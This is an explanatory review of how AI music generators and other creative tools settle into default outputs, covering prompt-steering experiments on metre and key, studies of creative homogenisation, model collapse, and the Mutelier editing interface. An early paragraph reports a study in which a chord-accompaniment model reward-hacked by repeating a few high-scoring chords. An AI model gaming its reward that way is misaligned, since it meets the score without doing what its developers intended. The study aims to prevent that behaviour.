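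Other developers use automatic scores or rules instead of asking listeners. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) builds its preference pairs using programs that score audio quality, musicality and how well the music matches the text. Listeners preferred the resulting music, and its rhythm became more stable. If the musicality score rewards a steady pulse, it could also penalise uneven metres, which would be worth testing. *Towards Hallucination-Free Music* (2025) trains a song generator on 25,459 pairs of generated songs to reduce hallucinated content. Reducing hallucinations this way need not make the music more conventional, but the chosen songs could also differ from the rejected ones in style.

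Ratings might also influence music without preference training. In *Beyond Prompted Agreement*, every prompt to LeVo2 began with a tag for very high musicality. If LeVo2's developers assigned such tags to training songs based on ratings, asking for the top rating would favour whatever the raters liked. LeVo2 mostly stayed in four-beat time when the researchers asked for three, but they used the same tag throughout, so their test cannot show whether the tag contributed.

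The clearest case of post-training reducing musical variety comes from a model trained without listener ratings. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model to choose chords while someone else plays a melody. The model cannot know which note comes next. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for chords that fitted the melody, and it learned to repeat a few simple ones that scored well. A penalty for moving away from a reference model was not enough to prevent this. The researchers then added a second network that learned to tell the model's chord sequences from those in the human data, and rewarded the model for sequences that passed as human. The chords became more varied and fitted the melody better, both in simulations and in sessions with 12 expert musicians.

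This is reward hacking, in which a model finds an easy way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. The experiment shows that an incomplete reward can make music repetitive even if no rater prefers familiar music. It covered only chords in live accompaniment, so it is weak evidence of how much variety a full song generator would lose.

There is also no evidence yet that post-training causes the defaults of the popular music generators. Keating and colleagues did not examine how the three models in their study were trained, so they could not tell whether ACE-Step's narrow output came from its data, its design or its post-training. Suno and Mureka keep the workings of their systems private, so it is unclear whether they train on their users' choices. Researchers could run a simpler test on the system that accepts a preference score. Without retraining anything, they could request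 the same piece many times at a low score and at a high one, then compare the keys, the beat groupings and the distances between clips.

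## What happens when a user asks for something else

The obvious way to avoid a default is to ask for something different. Keating and colleagues compared large batches of prompts, so they could not determine how well this works for a particular request. A request can fail because the user doesn't mention the relevant feature, or because the model doesn't respond when they do.

### What a short prompt leaves open

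A request is underspecified when many different outputs would satisfy it. For example, "Classical, piano and strings, 80 beats per minute" specifies the style, instruments and tempo, but leaves the key, metre, melody, form and dynamics to the system. The system fills these in with whatever its training has made likely.

The same happens with images. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of "a wedding cake", which may always come out tall, tiered and white. Such a picture fits the request, so the user has little reason to notice that the model filled in those details.

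Trying again may not reveal the choice either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on short programming tasks with details missing. On average, programs written for these tasks disagreed with one another 2.8 times as much as programs written for complete tasks. Yet for 50% to 73% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the test set, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically. Comparing them would not have shown a user that the task could mean anything else.

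### What people type into Suno and Udio

*Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real music prompts. It covers 101,953 songs published by 60,342 users of Suno and Udio. According to the preprint, 41,108 of the songs came with a prompt, and the median prompt was about 80 characters long, the length of "A melancholic indie folk song about leaving home, with acoustic guitar and cello".

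Some users wrote lists of terms, such as "modern country, contemporary folk, introspective". Others described a song's subject or sound in a sentence, often beginning "A song about". Most prompts mixed the two approaches. The researchers also classified the style tags that appeared at least ten times. Most were genres, mood words or instruments, and few were keys or tempos in beats per minute. The classification had no category for metre.

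Some users may still have asked for a metre, since the researchers left out tags that appeared only once, which made up four-fifths of the distinct tags. A few users typed chord progressions or tempos in square brackets among the lyrics. A Suno user warned in a guide that the system tends to ignore or sing long strings of such notes.

Suno's simple mode wrote the lyrics and the style tags from the user's description, so anyone who typed "a song about my dog" left even the genre to the software.

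In *From Prompting to Describing*, Park and Arthur (2026) asked listeners to describe clips generated from 200 of the Udio prompts. About 95% of the prompts named a genre and 74% included a story or subject. Instruments, moods and technical features such as tempo, key and metre appeared less often in the prompts than in the listeners' descriptions. People evidently notice and can describe some of these features, but don't think to ask for them.

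Prompts that mentioned concrete musical features matched listeners' descriptions better. In the quarter of prompts closest to what listeners wrote, 70% named an instrument or type of voice, compared with 18% in the quarter furthest away. For technical features, it was 48% compared with 26%. Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, because listeners often name instruments, so a prompt full of instruments will resemble their descriptions even if the model followed it only loosely.

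Musical training also affects what people ask for. In *VidTune* (2026), a study of a tool for making video soundtracks, creators with a musical background wrote prompts about genre, instruments and tempo, while the others mostly described the video or the reaction they wanted from viewers. One participant wanted more varied styles but did not "know how to get there". Another said the music often did not follow long prompts or timing cues.

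The Suno and Udio songs date from 2024, and users chose which ones to publish, so failed attempts are probably underrepresented. Both companies have since changed their interfaces. But if most users still don't specify a metre, they will get the default, however well the model follows instructions.

### Three versions of the same request

To find out what an instruction does, a researcher needs to know what the model would have produced without it. In *Beyond Prompted Agreement*, Yining Wang made three versions of each request: one that left a feature open and two that asked for different values of it. For Stable Audio 3, a recent text-to-music model, one such set was:

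- "classical, piano + strings, 80 BPM"
- the same text with "3/4 time signature" added
- the same text with "4/4 time signature" added

Within each set, Wang kept the random seed, the 30-second clip length and all other settings the same. Sixty-four sets tested beat grouping, combining four genres with four choices of instruments and four tempos each. Another 192 sets tested key, with each of the 24 keys as a target 16 times. Wang left out words that imply a metre, such as "waltz". Three systems (ACE-Step 1.5, Stable Audio 3 and LeVo2) each produced three clips per set, for a combined total of 2,304.

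Wang used the same detectors as Keating and colleagues, S-KEY and Beat This, and counted the most frequent beat grouping in each clip.

Four measures describe the results for a target such as four beats:

- The neutral rate, N, is the share of clips that have the target when the request leaves the feature open.
- Target attainment, A, is the share that have it when the request asks for it.
- The gain from adding the instruction is A − N.
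- The effect of changing the target is A − B, where B is the share that have the target when the request asks for the other value.

Suppose a model always writes in four by default and always obeys an instruction to use three or four. For four beats, N and A are both 100%, so the gain is zero because the model already writes in four without being asked. B is 0%, so the effect of changing the target is 100 percentage points. A second model that writes everything in four and ignores all instructions would have the same attainment and gain, but its B would be 100%, so the effect of changing the target would be zero.

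### Asking for four beats and getting fewer

The table shows how often each system produced the target beat grouping. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| System | Target | No instruction (N) | Target requested (A) | Other target requested (B) | Gain | Effect of changing the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio 3 | Three | 1.6% | 48.4% | 25.0% | +46.9 | +23.4 |
| Stable Audio 3 | Four | 96.9% | 56.3% | 14.1% | −40.6 | +42.2 |
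| ACE-Step 1.5 | Three | 1.6% | 26.6% | 0% | +25.0 | +26.6 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | Four | 81.3% | 85.9% | 32.8% | +4.7 | +53.1 |
| LeVo2 | Three | 4.7% | 3.1% | 3.1% | −1.6 | 0 |
| LeVo2 | Four | 89.1% | 87.5% | 90.6% | −1.6 | −3.1 |

Stable Audio 3 wrote 62 of 64 clips in four when the prompt left the metre open, but only 36 of 64 when the prompt asked for 4/4. Of the 26 clips that changed, 16 became three-beat clips. Asking for either three or four beats made clips in four less common than giving no instruction. The model did respond to the number, since clips in four were much more common when the prompt asked for four than when it asked for three.

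One possible explanation is that people who label music mention the time signature mainly when it is unusual, so the phrase "time signature" would suggest something other than 4/4, regardless of the number next to it. This is a guess, because the experiment did not cover the training captions. Extra text alone does not seem to be the cause, because adding a key to the prompt lowered the share of four-beat clips by only 6 points, though that test used a different set of musical contexts.

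Of the three systems, LeVo2 had the highest attainment for four beats (87.5%), even though it did not respond to the instructions. It would have ranked first in a test limited to 4/4. A few of its clips were in three without any instruction, so the model can apparently produce that metre. It lacks steerability, which is how well a user can get a model to produce an output it is capable of.

ACE-Step followed instructions more predictably than Stable Audio 3, but less strongly when asked for three beats to the bar. Those requests produced 17 clips in three and 21 in four.

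The results for key were better. ACE-Step produced the requested key in 66.7% of clips and Stable Audio 3 in 67.4%, although each key appeared on average only 3% to 6% of the time when the prompt didn't specify one. LeVo2 produced the requested key in 5.5% of clips, close to the 4.2% expected from choosing among 24 keys at random. Defaults explain very little of the first two systems' success, so their users can usually avoid C major by naming another key.

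ACE-Step's success varied between keys, and popularity does not explain the differences. The model produced C♯ minor in 15 of 16 clips but F major, a much more common key, in only two, and A♭ minor in one. Most musicians would call that last key G♯ minor, so the unusual name may have contributed to the low count. With 16 clips per key, only large differences like these are informative.

### How reliable the beat counts are

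Five experts rated 60 of the clips without knowing the instructions, and each clip received three ratings. Where a clear majority agreed, the detectors matched the majority's answer about 80% of the time for key and 75% for beat grouping. That is accurate enough to detect a fall from 97% to 56%, provided the detector makes similar mistakes with and without the instruction.

There is some reason to doubt the detector's counts. One listener checked five complete sets from Stable Audio 3 and agreed with the detector on four of the five clips without an instruction, four of the five with the four-beat instruction, and only one of the five with the three-beat instruction. The listener's counts still moved in the same directions as the detector's. Repeating 16 of the sets with three random seeds also gave similar changes, a rise of 42 points for three beats and a fall of 48 points for four. The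 fall in four-beat clips is therefore fairly secure, but the exact success rate for three beats remains uncertain.

Some apparent failures may be detector errors. When the prompt asked for three beats to the bar, the program labelled 12 Stable Audio 3 clips as having six, which could be three-beat music in which it missed every other downbeat. Counting those clips as successes would raise the success rate from 48% to 67%. When the prompt asked for four, the program labelled five clips as having two. Detectors often confuse two with four, but counting those clips as successes would raise the four-beat success rate only to 64%.

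### Wording and input fields

Wang then rephrased the beat instructions for 16 of the Stable Audio 3 sets, with three seeds each. Asking for "three beats per bar" instead of "3/4 time signature" reduced three-beat clips from 41.7% to zero. Asking for "four beats per bar" raised four-beat clips from 47.9% to 81.3%. With the new wording, the model produced mostly four-beat clips whichever number the prompt contained, so the increase does not show that it followed the instruction better. A longer version, "The music has three beats in each bar", also produced no three-beat clips.

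In a further test with one seed, the sentence "The time signature is 3/4." gave eight three-beat clips out of 16, while "Use three beats per bar." gave none. The wordings that worked contained both the fraction and the term "time signature", so the length of the instruction probably doesn't explain the difference. The test doesn't show whether the model responded to the fraction or the term.

ACE-Step has a separate field for the time signature, and Wang tested it with and without added text. Each figure in the table comes from only 16 sets.

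| How ACE-Step received the instruction | Three-beat clips when three requested | Effect of changing the target, for four beats |
|---|---|---|
| Field only | 4 of 16 | +37.5 points |
| "The time signature is 3/4." only | 4 of 16 | +12.5 points |
| "Use three beats per bar." only | 0 of 16 | +6.3 points |
| Field and first sentence | 8 of 16 | +62.5 points |
| Field and second sentence | 3 of 16 | +56.3 points |

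The model distinguished three from four more clearly with the field than with text alone, and combining the field with the time-signature sentence worked best. A difference of four clips could be luck, but the field helped with both sentences.

"3/4 time signature" and "three beats per bar" mean nearly the same to a musician, but nothing in the prompt box shows that a model responds to one and ignores the other. A user of Stable Audio 3 who wants ordinary 4/4 would do better to leave it out of the prompt, while an ACE-Step user loses nothing by asking for it. The next version of either model could make this advice out of date.

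A separate control for metre would help only if the model can use it. If a designer added a metre menu to Stable Audio 3 that pasted "4/4 time signature" into the prompt, choosing 4/4 would make the output less likely to be in 4/4. Developers can check a new control by generating the same piece with the control empty and at two different settings. A good result at one setting does not prove that the control works, as LeVo2 shows.

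### Images and video

Image models have a related problem. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses three versions of each request: one leaves a detail open, one asks for the stereotype and one asks for its opposite. Alibaba's Qwen-Image drew a man when the prompt was "a mover helping with relocation". It still drew a man in every image sampled when the prompt was "a woman mover helping with relocation".

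Across 1,831 scenes, when the prompt left the detail open, 52% of the images showed the stereotype and 5% showed the opposite. In the scenes with the strongest defaults, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time, while requests for the opposite succeeded 54% of the time and produced the stereotype 31% of the time.

When asked for the opposite of the stereotype, Qwen-Image did no worse in these scenes than in scenes with a weaker default, where it succeeded about 53% of the time. A strong default mainly helped requests that agreed with it. In Stable Audio 3, by contrast, asking for the usual metre made it rarer. Dai and colleagues chose scenes in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype, so the percentages do not describe image requests in general. Stable Diffusion 3 also showed a gap between requests for the stereotype and requests for its opposite.

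In video, *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) describes failed clips as correct answers to a simpler request. For example, a prompt for a sandcastle that a wave flattens late in the clip produced just a sandcastle on a beach. In all eight such cases, deleting the late event from the prompt produced a clip that showed the same simple scene as the failed one. The songwriter whose 7/8 groove came back in four likewise got the song he had asked for without its unusual part.

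### Five and seven beats

No known study has tested how often music generators produce a five- or seven-beat metre in audio when a user asks for one. Wang targeted only three- and four-beat metres. Beat This labelled two Stable Audio 3 clips as having five beats to the bar and one as having seven, but the prompts had asked for three, and these may be errors.

In the nearest test, from *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, Liu and Tang (2026) asked language models for short melodies in ABC, a written notation, and used a program to check whether every bar had the right length. Most of the requested metres were common ones such as 3/4, but without special training, no model met more than 37.8% of the requests for a metre. They then trained a small Qwen model using the program's results as the reward, and its success rate rose to 82.0%.

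The trained model did less well on metres that its training had not covered (5/4, 2/2, 9/8 and 12/8). When a request included one of these, the model met every condition 28.7% of the time, compared with at most 13.8% for the untrained models. These scores understate how often the metre itself was right, because they also depend on other conditions, such as key or length. However, the check only adds up note lengths, so a melody can pass with five beats' worth of notes in each bar and still not sound as if it were in five.

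Beat grouping would be a poor test of the songwriter's 7/8, because a detector that correctly found the three uneven beats of a 2+2+3 bar would report three beats per bar, the same as for a waltz. A useful test would also have to measure the length of each beat, or else ask listeners who know the rhythm.

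## How defaults spread through people's work

A model's defaults can make a culture less varied only if the model offers similar material to many people, and enough of them keep it, publish it and influence what others make. Later models may then train on the published works. Researchers have tested the early steps many times, mostly with short stories and brainstorming. The later steps take years, and there is less evidence for them.

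### Two early experiments

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

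Access to one idea raised the average rating for novelty by 5.4%, and access to five raised it by 8.1%. Ratings for usefulness, which included a story's chances of becoming a published book, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. Most of the gain went to writers who had scored low on a word test of creativity, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. The researchers used embeddings to compare each story with the average of the others in its group, on a scale up to 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each increase was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among unassisted stories. Stories by writers with AI access were also about four points closer to the AI's ideas than unassisted stories were, which suggests that the ideas anchored the writers.

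Each writer produced only one story, so the experiment could not show whether the AI narrowed each person's thinking or gave everyone similar ideas. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, separated these two possibilities. Their 33 participants did brainstorming tasks, such as suggesting improvements to a toy or listing the consequences of very weak gravity. They used ChatGPT for half of the tasks and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with advice such as "Turn it upside down", for the other half.

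Different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT than with the cards. Their average distance from the group's average idea was 0.24 with ChatGPT and 0.28 with the cards. The researchers found no clear difference in how varied each person's own ideas were (0.65 and 0.66), so ChatGPT did not seem to cause fixation, in which someone gets stuck on an early idea. With ChatGPT, participants came up with about one more idea per task and covered 27% more categories.

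The difference between groups was barely statistically significant, and a sample of 33 could easily miss a small effect within individuals. The cards may also have made people's ideas more varied than usual, since they are meant to provoke unusual thoughts. The experiment shows that ChatGPT produced more convergence than the cards, but not how ChatGPT compares with using no aid.

### Later experiments and meta-analyses

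Most later studies also found a loss of variety. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found that working with AI reduced the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average AI-assisted result would be less diverse than about 80% of the unassisted ones.

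Comparisons between human texts and purely AI-written ones show what could happen if everyone copied AI output. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets of ideas and found less variety with AI in all 32 comparisons. The effect ranged from 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations, so it evidently depends heavily on the task and the measure. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human essay added two to eight times as much diversity to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did.

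However, people seldom publish a first draft unchanged. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) recorded what users did with the drafts. In one trial 200 people wrote short stories, and in another 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half could use GPT-5 mini however they liked, and most of them asked it for at least one complete draft. The first drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up". By the embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the texts people submitted.

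Editing restored much of the variety, but the final AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike than unassisted ones in 19 of 28 tests that used embeddings. In the story trial, the difference in wording almost disappeared while the difference in embeddings remained. People seem to have changed the phrasing more than the plot or style.

Jo and Raghavan also offered half of the participants bonuses for originality and the other half bonuses for technical quality. Among AI users who wrote pitches, the originality bonus led to more varied texts on six of seven embedding measures. The smaller story trial showed no significant effect. People who aimed for originality still consulted the AI but copied less of its text. Stories by participants who copied little were about as varied as those written without AI. This does not prove that copying caused the similarity, because people chose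 how much to copy, and those with distinctive ideas may have had less use for the AI's text. People with more AI experience tended to copy more, so practice alone may not solve the problem.

Which part of the work a person does also matters. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, stories passed through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision, with a person or an AI model at each step. Stories produced entirely by AI received higher creativity ratings than those produced entirely by people, but they varied less. Variety increased much more when a person did the planning or revising than when a person did the writing or reviewing. Human revision lowered the creativity ratings, while human planning did not. The AI models tended to keep and elaborate what they received, so an unusual plan survived the later steps. Only 21 to 24 stories completed every step in each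 arrangement, so small differences between roles are uncertain.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* supports the other study's finding that variety is better preserved when a person produces the final version than when an AI model rewrites a human draft. When people wrote their own text from the AI's ideas, their scientific hypotheses varied more than those of people working alone, and their stories varied only slightly less. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the text, the results varied less in both tasks. This seems to contradict the benefit of human planning reported in the other study, but that study compared human planning with all-AI chains, not with people working alone.

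### Experiments in which AI increased variety

Some experiments found that AI made people's ideas more varied rather than more alike. For *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked 844 people from 48 countries to think of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre. Participants first saw example ideas, and each new idea became an example for the people who followed. In some of these chains, all the examples came from earlier participants, while in others ChatGPT supplied a few or many.

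Ideas varied more across people who had seen many AI examples, whether or not the examples were labeled as AI. A few AI examples had little effect. Even with many examples, the effect was modest, at 0.26 to 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation, and the creativity scores of individual ideas did not change. In chains with only human ideas, the ideas grew more alike over time, probably because each person built on the same recent examples. The AI's ideas interrupted that convergence.

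*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 879 people and GPT-4o took turns rewriting stories over 25 rounds. Every network started from the same story about John, who cannot find his key because his cat is playing with it. Contributors chose a story from a neighbour in the network and elaborated on it. Human-only networks had the least variety on average. AI-only networks had the most at first but lost some as their stories drifted towards space. Mixed networks gained variety and ended with the most.

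The way Shiiku and colleagues measured variety partly explains this result. They counted how many distinctive words the stories shared. People tended to keep John, the cat and the keys from the original story, so their versions scored as less diverse.

*AI Can Enhance Creativity in Social Networks* (2024) also reports more distinct and more varied ideas, but its AI recommended which participants to follow rather than writing ideas. The result is evidence that software can spread people's attention more widely, but it doesn't show that AI-written suggestions increase variety. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), a small variation on Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories did not become more alike when the AI's ideas came from a range of personas.

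### Why the results differ

One difference is how many people use the AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* gives a formula for this. Suppose a share x of people use the same assistant and the rest work alone. The average difference between two randomly chosen works is

D(x) = (1 − x)² D₀ + x² D₁ + 2x(1 − x) D₂

D₀ is the average difference between two unassisted works, D₁ between two assisted works, and D₂ between one of each. Each weight is the probability of drawing that kind of pair. In a hypothetical case, D₀ is 0.60, D₁ is 0.40 and D₂ is 0.65, so assisted works resemble one another but differ from unassisted works.

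| Share of people who use the assistant | Average difference between two works |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.51 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

When only a few people use a source, they add variety by bringing in unfamiliar material, but variety falls sharply once most people use the same one. In the study's own data, variety generally declined with adoption when everyone used one model in a simple way. When the assistant drew on a mixture of models and personas, variety rose before falling in several cases. The researchers simulated adoption by mixing works they had collected separately, so the results leave out any influence users have on one another.

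That influence is another reason for the disagreement. Doshi and Hauser's unassisted writers worked in isolation, so the AI was the only source of shared ideas. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people without AI were already copying one another. Working musicians hear one another's songs all the time, so experiments on isolated writers may overstate how much variety musicians have to lose.

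Participants in the studies also used the AI's output in different ways. Someone who sees an AI idea among several others still has to invent something, while someone who asks for a complete draft only has to edit it. A music generator that returns a finished track is closer to providing a complete draft, the use for which the evidence of homogenisation is stronger.

### Why people accept finished-looking output

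Anderson and colleagues suggest that homogenisation depends partly on how much work remains between a suggestion and a finished idea. Someone designing a stuffed toy has to interpret a card that reads "Turn it upside down" before they can use it, and different people will interpret it differently. ChatGPT's responses already looked like finished ideas. Participants credited themselves with 48% of the responsibility for ideas developed with ChatGPT, compared with 64% for those developed with the cards. Only one person copied an entire response, but many pasted in selected ideas.

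*Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to websites. In vibe coding, a person describes a website in ordinary language and an AI system builds it. The researchers reviewed 63 articles, posts and papers about vibe coding and tried six popular tools. A user might ask for "a playful website appealing to children", leaving the layout, colours, fonts and much of the content open. The tool fills in all of these at once and shows a working page.

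Generative AI tools remove steps that once gave designers time to compare options. A page that already looks professional gives a beginner little reason to question it. Changing it is also risky, because the user may not understand the code and a new request may break something that worked. Shin and colleagues call the result a "good enough" trap. When they asked for a website for a Japanese retail chain, the tools produced minimalist pages and presented them as a Japanese preference, although Japanese web design often includes much more information. Their analysis explains how users might accept defaults, but it does not measure how often they do.

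Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, studied 73 websites that graduate students had made for different real businesses with AI tools, mostly Lovable. The grading rules rewarded "creative and original design that avoids generic AI aesthetics". Even so, a program sorted 64 of the sites into six visual styles. The most common style, a banner above a grid of identical cards, included sites for two IT firms, a barber and a credit-card rewards app. With other settings, the program produced between three and twelve styles.

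The researchers estimate that the 73 sites amounted to about 12 effectively different designs, for businesses of about 22 effectively different types. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the count of businesses treats a bakery and a restaurant as completely different, while the count of designs falls whenever two pages partly resemble each other. The study also has no comparison group of sites made without AI. Boussioux and colleagues cite earlier research that found websites growing more similar after 2007, before generative AI, partly because designers shared code libraries. The sites are therefore clear evidence of recurring designs, but not of how much AI contributed to them.

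Recordings of nine students at work give a better view of how people accept defaults. Only 15 (3.4%) of the students' 440 spoken judgments about the AI's output concerned originality. They mostly discussed whether the page worked and looked good, and they made no spoken judgment after about a quarter of the prompts. Their early prompts asked for whole pages, while later ones mainly asked for small adjustments. In the few cases where the researchers could compare speech with prompts, students omitted from their prompts 11 of the 38 wishes they had said aloud, including one not to use AI-generated images. An AI model did most of the initial coding of these recordings, so the exact counts are provisional.

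In a survey, the students gave themselves an average of 67 out of 100 for leading the work. This rating had almost no correlation with how distinctive their sites were (0.06), and the same was true of their satisfaction and their pride in the quality. With 57 or 58 responses, a weak relationship remains possible. But a student who sees only their own site has no direct way to judge whether it resembles the other 72.

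### What music producers report

Musicians may also change their plans to suit the tool. In *AI-Assisted Music Production*, 17 producers had one hour to make a piece of music using MusicGen alongside their usual software. Several did not get the sound they had in mind. One decided to use the generated samples only in the background because they did not work as main elements. Another said the tool had "redefined my project". All but one said they would use such a tool while looking for ideas, when a default can influence everything that follows.

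Changing a plan does not necessarily make the music more conventional. One producer reworked the clips in an audio editor and discovered "a very new direction of experimental music". The study did not measure whether the finished pieces were alike, so it cannot show whether changes more often make the music conventional or experimental. One participant said that the model "fell short" on ethnic genres, so a musician from such a tradition would probably have to give up more of the original idea than a pop producer whose style the model handles well.

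### From published works to shared norms

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2024) argue in *Patterns of Creativity* that users of image generators copy one another's prompts as well as accepting the model's defaults. Guides and online communities pass around phrases such as "cinematic", "highly detailed" and "8k", which early versions of Stable Diffusion needed for good results. Newer versions depend on them less, but users may keep adding them out of habit.

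Evidence from real publishing is mixed. Boussioux and colleagues describe two studies of an online art platform. In the first, artists who adopted image generators produced more novel work, yet the average novelty of works on the platform fell. In the second, AI-assisted artists added more novel work in total because they published much more. Someone browsing at random could therefore see more similar work even as the number of unusual works grew. Audiences benefit from those unusual works only if they can find them.

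People who absorb an AI system's habits could keep them after they stop using it. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which people's work remained more alike after they lost access to AI. Beginners may be especially likely to learn a default as a rule. In the study by Hu and colleagues, some beginners took C major to be the right answer. These findings make a lasting effect plausible, but they do not show that a whole musical culture has narrowed.

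Keeping groups partly separate may protect against the spread of defaults. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* cites evidence that groups solve problems better when their subgroups are only partly connected, because this delays agreement. Regional music scenes may work in a similar way, unless their musicians all use the same generator.

### Training on AI-made works

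Published AI works can also end up in the training data of later models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text to replace them, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the cycle. Rare content disappeared first, and later the output became repetitive or meaningless. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

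Researchers call this deterioration over generations model collapse, which is different from mode collapse. Chance alone can start it. Suppose 1% of songs have an uneven metre, and a model generates 100 songs, each with a 1% chance of having one. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, if the next model trains only on those 100 songs, it has no examples of an uneven metre to learn from, and neither do the models after it.

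Developers do not normally throw away their human data, however. In the same paper, keeping 10% of the original text made the decline much smaller. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, then compared replacing old data with adding new AI-made data to it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulate, the added errors shrink quickly enough to give the limit

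1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error. The experiments with text, images and molecules also showed that accumulating data prevented the runaway decline.

The dispute has since shifted to milder kinds of harm. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small fixed share of AI-made data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reply in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) that researchers use "model collapse" for several different problems, and that the most catastrophic of these depend on unrealistic conditions. The two positions are compatible, since a model can stop improving without failing catastrophically.

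Dilution is a more realistic danger than collapse for minority styles. Suppose a collection has 100,000 human songs, 2% of which have an uneven metre, and a developer adds 900,000 AI songs, 0.1% of which have one. The number of such songs rises from 2,000 to 2,900, but their share falls from 2% to 0.29%. Keeping the human recordings prevents the style from disappearing, but a model that reproduces the new proportions will produce it only about a seventh as often as one that reproduces the original proportions. The developer could give the human songs more weight in training, but only if it can still identify them.

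## An interface that lets musicians edit the system's reasoning

Defaults spread only when people accept them, and someone given a finished piece can do little except accept it or try again. Hu and colleagues built Mutelier (short for Music Atelier), a music tool that lets users object to a single step between the request and the music.

Hu and colleagues see defaults as a question of authority. A musician has to squeeze a detailed idea into a short prompt, and the model fills in what the prompt leaves out. The musician cannot see how the model interpreted the prompt, can change that interpretation only by rewording the prompt, and may lose an unusual idea to a mainstream one. The researchers propose a design principle for each of these problems. Contestability means users can see and dispute how the system interprets a request. Agency means they can redirect the process and have their changes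 carried into later output. Plurality means the system preserves unconventional ideas instead of replacing them with conventional ones.

### The three parts of Mutelier

The first part is the reasoning surface, an on-screen list of the steps the system reports taking to turn a request into music. The composition student who wanted a gentle, slightly unstable piano phrase could read there that the system had interpreted "gentle" as a slow tempo and "unstable" as a suspension, a note that clashes with the chord until it moves to one that fits. Users can delete, add or annotate steps.

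The second part is redirection, where the system regenerates the music from the edited steps. The student deleted the step that resolved the clash and asked the system to leave the clash unresolved. The next version kept it, and she said the phrase finally had the "small tremble" she had imagined. This is the best documented case in the paper, because Hu and colleagues print the edits from the system's logs as well as her recollection.

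The third part, the drift notice, warns the user when the system detects that the output is returning to defaults. It also offers branches, which are alternative versions that keep the unusual idea. The songwriter who wanted a 7/8 groove had also made a strange synthesizer sound, and each new version smoothed it a little more until it resembled an ordinary pop background. With the branches, he could go back towards the original sound.

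### How the musicians compared three versions

Hu and colleagues recruited 180 active musicians in three groups of 60. Beginners had composed for up to a year, intermediates for one to ten years, and advanced musicians for more than ten. Everyone used three versions of the tool, all running on GPT-4o.

| Version | What the musician sees | What the musician can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | The music | The prompt |
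| Visible reasoning | The music and the stated steps | The prompt |
| Mutelier | The music, the stated steps and drift notices | The prompt, the steps and the choice of branch |

Each musician used each version for two weeks, with a week off in between, and the order varied from person to person. With every version, they completed a project of their own and three set tasks, which were accompanying a melody, continuing an excerpt and composing from a written description. Afterwards they rated 15 statements, five for each design principle, on a scale from 1 to 7. The system logged their edits, and the researchers interviewed six musicians, two from each group.

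Mutelier received the highest average ratings for contestability, agency and plurality, followed by the visible-reasoning version and then the prompt-only version. However, beginners found it hard to decide what to edit, and intermediate musicians had to stay alert to avoid losing their ideas.

Advanced musicians gave lower ratings than the others. Hu and colleagues argue that this is not a design flaw, because existing tools already favour expert intuition and so the people with the least authority had the most to gain. It is at least as plausible that experts notice more often when the system has not carried out an edit, or that they work by ear in ways that are hard to write down as steps. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the tool could force such tacit skill into an overly rational form. The lower ratings matter because the advanced group included the musicians who were defending minority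 traditions.

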